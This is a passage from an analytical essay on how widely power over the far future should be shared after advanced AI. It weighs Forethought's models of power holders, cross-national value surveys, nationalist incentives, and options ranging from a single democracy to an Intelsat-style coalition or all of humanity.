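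If destroyers are ruled out, these models no longer have an upper limit on the number of power holders. A million, the top of Forethought's range, is then enough, and eight billion would do just as well, so there is no reason in them to exclude anyone.

If people value the shared good only a billionth as much as their private projects, a million power holders won't fund it, and at least a billion people have to take part. Forethought's essay on moral public goods calls ratios of a few thousand or a few million "quite plausible" and a few billion "somewhat plausible". If the evenly spread guess extends down to one in a billion, a million power holders have only a 67% chance of being enough.

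Even then, 1/m is a minimum. With exactly that many people, the deal leaves everyone no better off, so nobody has a reason to make it. Larger groups gain more from the deal but find it harder to coordinate. In Forethought's analysis of assurance contracts, the larger gains outweighed the extra difficulty.

Forethought also worries that adding people could make deals within smaller groups more attractive. It imagines ten people from ten different nations, who each value their own nation's glory 80% as much as copies of themselves, and matter arranged to produce pleasure 11% as much. They fund pleasure together, because 10 × 0.11 = 1.1 is more than the 1 each would get from copies. Forethought says that if there were two people from each nation, each pair would fund national glory instead. But a pair would get only 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 from national glory, while all twenty would get 20 × 0.11 = 2.2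 from pleasure. Doubling the group without changing its mix doubles the value of both deals, so the deal among everyone stays ahead. A different mix of loyalties could change the choice, such as a group in which most people came from one nation.

If all the power holders belong to one close-knit group, the figures for small numbers of them are far too high. With a hundred officials who shared the same outlook, the future's expected value would be 2%, the same as with a lone ruler, instead of 18%. Adding more people like them wouldn't help to find rare values, so no number would be enough. Such a group would be less likely to include a destroyer, and its members might easily agree on something to fund together, but it could be something nobody outside the group valued.

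Forethought thinks this problem is milder when power is less tightly concentrated, for example among owners of capital. It concludes that preventing AI-enabled coups by small groups is particularly important compared with preventing more diffuse concentrations of power, such as rising wealth inequality. The logarithmic pattern supports this conclusion, and the similarity of conspirators strengthens it.

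One ruler would be enough if nearly everyone would eventually adopt the right values and act on them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes that even a global dictatorship could then have a good chance of producing a mostly great future, and that a surprising number of people who read early drafts held this view. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such agreement is unlikely. A lone ruler would need a 37% chance of having the right values to match 10,000 randomly chosen people in the table's third column. If nobody would ever reach good values, adding people wouldn't help. Spreading power does the most good when people who would reach good values are rare but do exist.

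### What the estimate leaves out

The best guess in Forethought's essay on moral diversity is that the true optimum is higher than the models suggest, because they leave out unfairness, illegitimacy and the selection effect. The models also assume linear values, and diminishing returns would probably strengthen the case for diversity. The author warns that the results are very sensitive to guesses about how many people would reach the right values, and that readers with a different view of what is right might choose different figures.

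But some of the omitted considerations favour smaller groups. The essay lists conflict and coordination problems among the downsides of moral diversity, but it quantifies only the risk from destroyers, not the harm from wars, ordinary extortion or majorities that ban what minorities value. A government that kept the peace and protected minorities could limit these harms even with billions of power holders. Without such a government, the author's expectation that the best number is above the range is much less secure.

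### Judgements that answer other questions

In the replies to MacAskill and Moorhouse on the Effective Altruism Forum, commenters discuss whether spreading power helps but don't give a best number of power holders. If OscarD is right that concentration by itself only increases variance, a particular number can be best only because of other factors, such as trade, shared funding or destroyers. If harms grow with the number of actors, as Moorhouse suggests they might, the best number would be lower on views that are especially sensitive to harm, but he didn't estimate by how much.

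In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka argues that nearly any human ruler would be better than an empty universe, so he would rather somebody won the race to build obedient AI than nobody did. He still favours broad representation, partly because handing the future to whoever races fastest would encourage arms races. His preference for a bad ruler over none is compatible with Forethought's estimate, in which a lone ruler has an expected value of 2%, which is better than nothing but much worse than 10,000 power holders. But Forethought's models can't support that preference, because their worst outcome is worth zero and so they leave out the futures full of suffering that his critics fear.

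Forethought's essay on human takeover compares a person who seizes power with an AI that does. In both cases, the takeover is evidence that the ruler has bad values, because the selection effect applies to the person and an AI takeover suggests that attempts to give the AI good values failed. This comparison could help someone choose between a human and an AI as sole ruler, but it doesn't show how many rulers there should be.

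In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and closer analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%. This figure averages over all the ways power might end up distributed, so it isn't evidence for any particular number of power holders. It is far below the model's 50% for a million power holders because the model assumes that deals succeed, nobody makes threats and bodhisattvas are as common as rivals.

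MacAskill's estimate suggests a limit on what spreading power could achieve by itself. Suppose the future is worth 7.5% of its possible value on average, and there is a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up in control, as Torges estimated on somewhat different assumptions. If those futures are worth nothing, the others must be worth about 9.7% on average. Preventing such concentration would then raise the average by only about two percentage points, and about 90% of the possible value would still be lost.

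Two percentage points would still be a large gain compared with other things people could do for the future. MacAskill calculates that if humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, raising the value of the future given survival from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as eliminating the 20% risk that it doesn't survive.

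## One nation, a coalition of democracies, or all of humanity

Forethought estimates that 10,000 to 1 million power holders would be best if they differ as much as randomly chosen people do. Nearly every democracy has at least 10,000 citizens. Estonia has about 1.4 million people, so on a literal reading of the models, humanity would lose very little if Estonians alone decided what happened to 20 billion galaxies.

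This conclusion assumes that citizens really hold power, that their values are nearly as varied as humanity's, and that they would pay for things that matter to people everywhere.

### Whether citizens hold the power

Voters choose their leaders only every few years, and a leader with obedient AI could make permanent decisions about space before the next election. Torges expects most of the risk of extreme power concentration to come from routes involving a head of government, and democracies have heads of government too. If the government depended on one company's AI, the company might hold the real power.

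In the averages based on Forethought's guesses, a million power holders achieve about 50% of the possible value and a lone ruler about 2%, leaving destroyers aside. Suppose a nation has an 80% chance of staying under its citizens' control and otherwise falls to one person. Its expected value is then

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 2% ≈ 40%.

Giving the rest of humanity a vote adds nothing to this figure unless it changes the 80%. Raising the 80% to 90% adds almost five percentage points.

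Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants democracies to lead in AI but worries about how they might use it at home. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* (2026), he names four technologies that autocracies could use to oppress their citizens: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda that continues for years, and AI strategic advisers. He thinks democracies should use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". The Decoder reports that his main concern about the weapons and advisers is that there would be too few "fingers on the button". Autonomous weapons might carry out an illegal order that human soldiers could refuse.

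A world government with one commander-in-chief would have the same weakness, and there would be no foreign power to resist a coup. A coalition is less vulnerable because each member has its own courts, army and intelligence service, and a strong reason to watch for a takeover attempt by another member's leader. But this helps only if the other members have some control over the AI.

### Differences within and between countries

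To compare a nation's variety with humanity's, researchers split the variation in people's answers into differences between countries' averages and differences among people in the same country. The share that lies between countries is

r = between-country variance / (between-country variance + within-country variance).

If r were 100%, everyone in a country would agree. If it were 0%, every country would have the same average.

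*Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. It used surveys of students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and World Values Survey samples from 62 countries. Values to do with autonomy, relationships and competence were important almost everywhere. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) reports that country explains, on average, only 2% to 12% of individual differences in values.

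Other measures give higher figures. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, combined 558 studies of cultural values, such as individualism, and found that about 80% of the variation was within countries. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (2025) used World Values Survey answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries and found that r depends heavily on the topic.

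| Subject | Share of variation between countries |
| --- | --- |
| General value priorities | 2–12% |
| Science and technology | 9% |
| Economic values | 13% |
| Corruption, migration | 17% each |
| Cultural values in the 558 studies | about 20% |
| Religion | 26% |
| Sexuality | 31% |

Two people from the same country typically differ √(1 − r) times as much as two people chosen from the whole world. That is about 95% as much when r is 10%, and 83% as much even for sexuality. On these measures, a large nation contains most of humanity's variety.

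But a nation's majority can be unrepresentative of humanity. Suppose humanity is evenly split on some question, and opinions follow a bell curve both within countries and between their averages. If r is 10%, a country one standard deviation above the average country splits 63–37. If r is 31%, it splits 75–25, and a country equally far below the average splits 25–75. If a majority can ban something everywhere, it matters a great deal which country votes, even though both have many people on each side.

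The model with bodhisattvas and rivals gives a similar result when values are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 people in every nation is a rival. Nations are equally large, and bodhisattvas make up 0.2 in 10,000 people in half of them and 1.8 in 10,000 in the other half. If all of humanity shares power, bodhisattvas and rivals are equally common and the future is worth 50% of what it could be. If one nation rules, the future is worth 17% or 64%, depending on the kind of nation, for an average of about 40%. Including everyone is better than picking a nation at random, but this gain is small compared with the gain from replacing a lone ruler with a nation. Someone sure that their own nation was the better kind would prefer it to rule alone, although people in other nations might be just as sure about theirs.

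The surveys may also miss important differences. Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, mostly students, to describe situations in which particular values mattered. The examples often differed between countries, although people in a second study could usually match examples from another country to the right value. The paper also cites evidence that people in Turkey value equality as much as other Europeans do but support gender equality less. Two nations might likewise agree that the galaxies should be full of free people but disagree about what freedom allows.

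The size of differences within countries relative to differences between them may also change. Greenfield (2013) argues that cities, schooling and the internet have made people within countries less alike and countries more alike. But in the World Values Survey, countries' averages have moved apart on many questions since 1981, so it is risky to assume that national differences will fade on their own.

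### When people put their own nation first

A nation could be as varied as humanity and still spend the galaxies on itself. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values benefits to their nation 100 times as much as a good that everyone in the world values. They can make a deal with 1 billion compatriots to fund national benefits, or with 10 billion people worldwide to fund the universal good. If everyone contributes one unit of resources, the two deals are worth

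100 × 1 billion = 100 billion

and

1 × 10 billion = 10 billion.

The national deal is ten times better for the nationalist, even though it involves a tenth as many people.

More generally, let w be the value someone places on national benefits relative to the universal good, and let s be their nation's share of all resources. They prefer the universal deal only if

w < 1/s.

If the nation controls a tenth of the resources, its citizens prefer the universal deal when w is below 10. If it controls everything, s is 1, so they prefer that deal only when they care more about the universal good than about their own nation. The table shows which deal people prefer when equally large nations share power and everyone has the same w.

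| Value of national benefits relative to the universal good (w) | One nation | Five nations | Ten nations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Universal | Universal | Universal |
| 3 | National | Universal | Universal |
| 8 | National | National | Universal |
| 100 | National | National | National |

Adding nations can therefore change what people fund even when adding citizens would not. In Forethought's small example, ten people from ten nations fund pleasure together. If they came from five nations, each pair of compatriots would do better by funding national glory, which is worth 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 to each of them, than by funding pleasure, which is worth 10 × 0.11 = 1.1.

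People in powerful nations have the most reason to reject a universal deal. Americans are about 4% of humanity, so under equal shares per person they would prefer the universal deal if w were below about 24. But the United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so if shares followed output, w would have to be below about 4. If people care 100 times as much about their nation, even giving power to all of humanity won't make them fund universal goods, except perhaps in nations with less than 1% of the resources.

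National spending may not be wasted, though. On many moral views, a galaxy full of flourishing Norwegians would be almost as valuable as one full of flourishing people from everywhere. A galaxy full of monuments to Norway would be worth much less. People's national wishes may also be easy to satisfy. If Norwegians wanted only a million galaxies for Norway, they could spend the other 19.999 billion on something else.

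Wider control also makes it harder to pay for shared goods, because nations already have tax systems but humanity as a whole doesn't.

### The case for a democratic lead

Some writers want democracies to reach the most powerful AI first. In a 2026 policy paper, Anthropic hopes democracies can secure "a commanding lead by 2028" and avoid a neck-and-neck race with the Chinese Communist Party. The company supports export controls on chips and measures against Chinese companies that copy American models. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, says that democracies must outpace autocracies but move carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a healthy lead would give the United States and its allies time to make superintelligence safe. He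 argued that with only a few weeks' lead, they might have to skip precautions to stay ahead.

Accountability is a strong reason to prefer democracies. Voters can remove their leaders, courts can overrule them and journalists can expose them. An autocrat in negotiations might represent only himself, however many people he ruled. A small group of allies could also make decisions faster than 190 governments, and spies would have fewer places to steal the technology from.

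Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it would gain from restrictions on its Chinese competitors. Critics accuse it of stoking fear to limit competition, and others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. These interests are a reason to check its claims about China carefully, but they don't weaken the argument about accountability.

A bigger difficulty is how autocracies would respond. Amodei also favours using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A government that expected this would have strong reason to race harder, steal the technology or attack before the democracies' lead became decisive. The promise of a calm, careful lead is plausible only if the autocracies can't catch up and don't expect ruin if they lose.

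The case for a democratic lead is also mostly about who should build the technology first. Democracies that built it first could then share the galaxies with everyone, but accountability to their own voters gives them little reason to, because foreigners can't vote them out.

Forethought prefers a coalition to a single nation. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. It focuses on a project that several democratic governments, including the United States, would sponsor and oversee. Such a project could make dictatorship less likely than an American one would, seem more legitimate to outsiders, and give its members a temporary monopoly that would let them slow down. In the overview of its series on the idea, Forethought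 proposes to give the other countries real influence over only a few decisions and let the United States decide the rest. This makes the plan more realistic, because the United States might reject anything stronger. But a bad American government could then do a lot of damage unless the other members' few powers included the ability to stop it.

### The case for including everyone

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky proposes that the AI consult all of humanity, partly so that people have no motive to fight over who sets its goals. He would give the programmers who build it no more say than anyone else.

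Yudkowsky tests this with a man called Dennis, who thinks it would be fair for him to own the world. Yudkowsky would consider Dennis's advice only after deleting Dennis's name from it. Dennis could still recommend a general rule, but no general rule that others could accept would give him everything. Yudkowsky then imagines unusually thoughtful al-Qaeda programmers who ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew building the same AI. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless because he wouldn't do it. They couldn't persuade him to include only Muslims either, so they would ask him to include everyone, and they should follow the same advice themselves.

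"America should decide" fails this test, because a Chinese programmer would replace "America" with "China". "Accountable governments should decide" does better because it names no country, and Americans who accepted it would have to give up their say if their own government stopped being accountable. But a ruler who would lose his share of power under this rule still has a reason to fight it.

Equal shares may not satisfy the side that expects to win, either. Suppose two blocs are racing, the stronger has a 70% chance of winning, and accidents and fighting would destroy a fifth of the future's value. If each bloc has linear values and sees no value in the other's victory, racing is worth

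0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

to the stronger bloc and

0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

to the weaker one. Both would prefer to split the galaxies 60–40. But if the stronger bloc has 1 billion of the world's 8 billion people, equal shares per person would give it only 12.5%, so it would rather race. With easily satisfied values it would gladly accept 12.5%, which is 2.5 billion galaxies. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore most persuasive when nobody knows who will win or when people don't want very much. He acknowledges that he doesn't know whether even cautious, well-meaning projects would find something to fight over.

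There is also the matter of consent. 80,000 Hours puts the number of people in electoral democracies at over two billion, so even a coalition of all of them would exclude most of humanity. People in Belarus would lose their say over the future because their ruler had already taken away their say over Belarus. If everyone has a right to a say in decisions this large, their exclusion is wrong even if the coalition uses the galaxies well. (Including all of humanity would still leave out animals and any conscious AI systems.)

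Wider inclusion also protects people in case the democracies don't stay democratic. Hungary was a democracy when it joined the European Union in 2004, but in 2022 the European Parliament declared that it was no longer a full democracy. The other members couldn't suspend Hungary's vote unless they all agreed.

Suppose each democracy has a 20% chance of becoming an autocracy before the coalition settles the future. If one nation has control, the risk is 20%. If five equal members decide by majority and their risks are independent, the chance that at least three become autocracies is about 6%. But if one member can make most decisions alone, the risk for those decisions is still 20%. Members of a close alliance also share media, technology and political movements, so they might become autocracies together. People outside the alliance would be better able to resist if they already had some secure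 power of their own.

### Governments or people

Including every country can still leave people with unequal say, or none. If each state had one vote, Tuvalu's 10,000 people would have as much say as India's 1.4 billion. Dividing shares by population would be fairer to India, but China's share, about a sixth of the total, would go to the leaders of one party.

If every government represented only its leader, about 190 people would share power. Forethought guesses that 100 randomly chosen power holders would achieve only 18% of the possible value on average, so one working democracy would be much better than a council of every ruler in the world. A mixture of democracies and autocracies would also be better than such a council, because the democracies would represent millions of voters.

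Sending officials from many countries may add less variety than it seems to. *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries* used World Values Survey data on 268,992 people in 95 countries and found that highly educated people are culturally closer to Western, rich, democratic countries than less educated people are. Diplomats from 190 countries, nearly all with degrees, might therefore agree with one another more than their populations would.

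Yudkowsky's proposal avoids this problem because his AI would consult people's own wishes and ignore their governments. A less ambitious plan could hold each person's share in trust until they could use it without fear of punishment, so that a North Korean, for example, could own a galaxy that the North Korean government had no control over.

But this plan would do little to make autocrats cooperate. A ruler might agree to stop racing in return for a sixth of the galaxies, but might see the offer as a threat if the galaxies went to their subjects instead. Giving shares to people rather than governments therefore does more to improve the future's value but less to prevent a fight. A compromise might promise autocrats that nobody will overthrow them on Earth while reserving the galaxies for their people. That would be a lot to give up for peace, because it would leave millions under oppressive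 governments, perhaps for a long time.

### Arrangements in between

A coalition could begin with a few democracies and grow. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes modelling it on Intelsat, the organisation that countries founded to own a global satellite network. *My favourite version of an international AGI project* describes a path in which campaigners persuade the United States to open talks, and a small group of democracies then forms the coalition.

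Intelsat began in 1964 under an interim agreement that gave the United States about 61% of the ownership. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's voting share at 40%, and the organisation eventually had more than 100 members. So a dominant country has given up majority control of a valuable technology on roughly the schedule it promised. But AGI might give a country the power to ignore everyone else, which satellites didn't do for the United States. The Soviet Union also stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival network, and a rival AGI project would be far more dangerous.

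Growth gives outsiders a reason to wait instead of building their own systems. A reply in the discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* similarly argues that countries inside the project would have less incentive to develop frontier AI themselves. It also suggests dividing encrypted pieces of the AI model among the founding members. If there were five pieces and running the model took four, a leader who seized one government would need the help of three others.

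Existing members might refuse to let anyone else in. If ten equal members admitted an eleventh, each member's share would fall from 10% to about 9.1%, so a member with linear values would lose an eleventh of what it had. The founders could reduce this risk by fixing the entry conditions in advance and letting an independent court decide who meets them.

Reserving a share for non-members doesn't depend on later goodwill in the same way. In the two-bloc example, both sides would do better than by racing if the stronger bloc reserved between 24% and 44% of the galaxies for outsiders. With 40% reserved, 7 billion outsiders would have 8 billion galaxies. Coalition citizens would get over ten times as much per person, so the division would be far from fair. Reserving a share would prevent a race only if outsiders believed the coalition would hand the galaxies over, which is hard to guarantee once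 the coalition has overwhelming power.

The coalition could also postpone the largest decisions. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) argues that if progress speeds up enough after a company, country or coalition builds AGI, the first project could become a world government in practice without anyone having planned it. Forethought therefore recommends that a coalition of democracies build AGI under explicitly interim arrangements and give other countries major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. MacAskill describes the note as work in progress, and it leaves open how to make those assurances credible.

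The expansion of the universe carries only a few galaxies a year out of reach, so the coalition would lose only a few hundred of the 20 billion by waiting a century. People alive now would lose much more if they had to wait for medicine or an end to poverty, but the coalition could share those benefits immediately and leave the distant galaxies until more people could take part.

Yudkowsky points out that a collective decision process can later give individuals control of their own affairs, but a process that starts with fixed individual control may have no way to change its own rules. He also thinks blocking an action should take less agreement than carrying one out. An interim government could apply this by letting a large minority of humanity, including people outside the coalition, block irreversible steps such as launching settlement ships. Ordinary decisions would need only the coalition's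 approval.

A minority with the power to block decisions could demand concessions in return for letting anything proceed, and the coalition's leaders might use the deadlock as an excuse to stay in charge. A fixed end date would help only if someone could enforce it. For example, the pieces of the AI model could stop working after 20 years unless representatives of people outside the coalition agreed to renew them.
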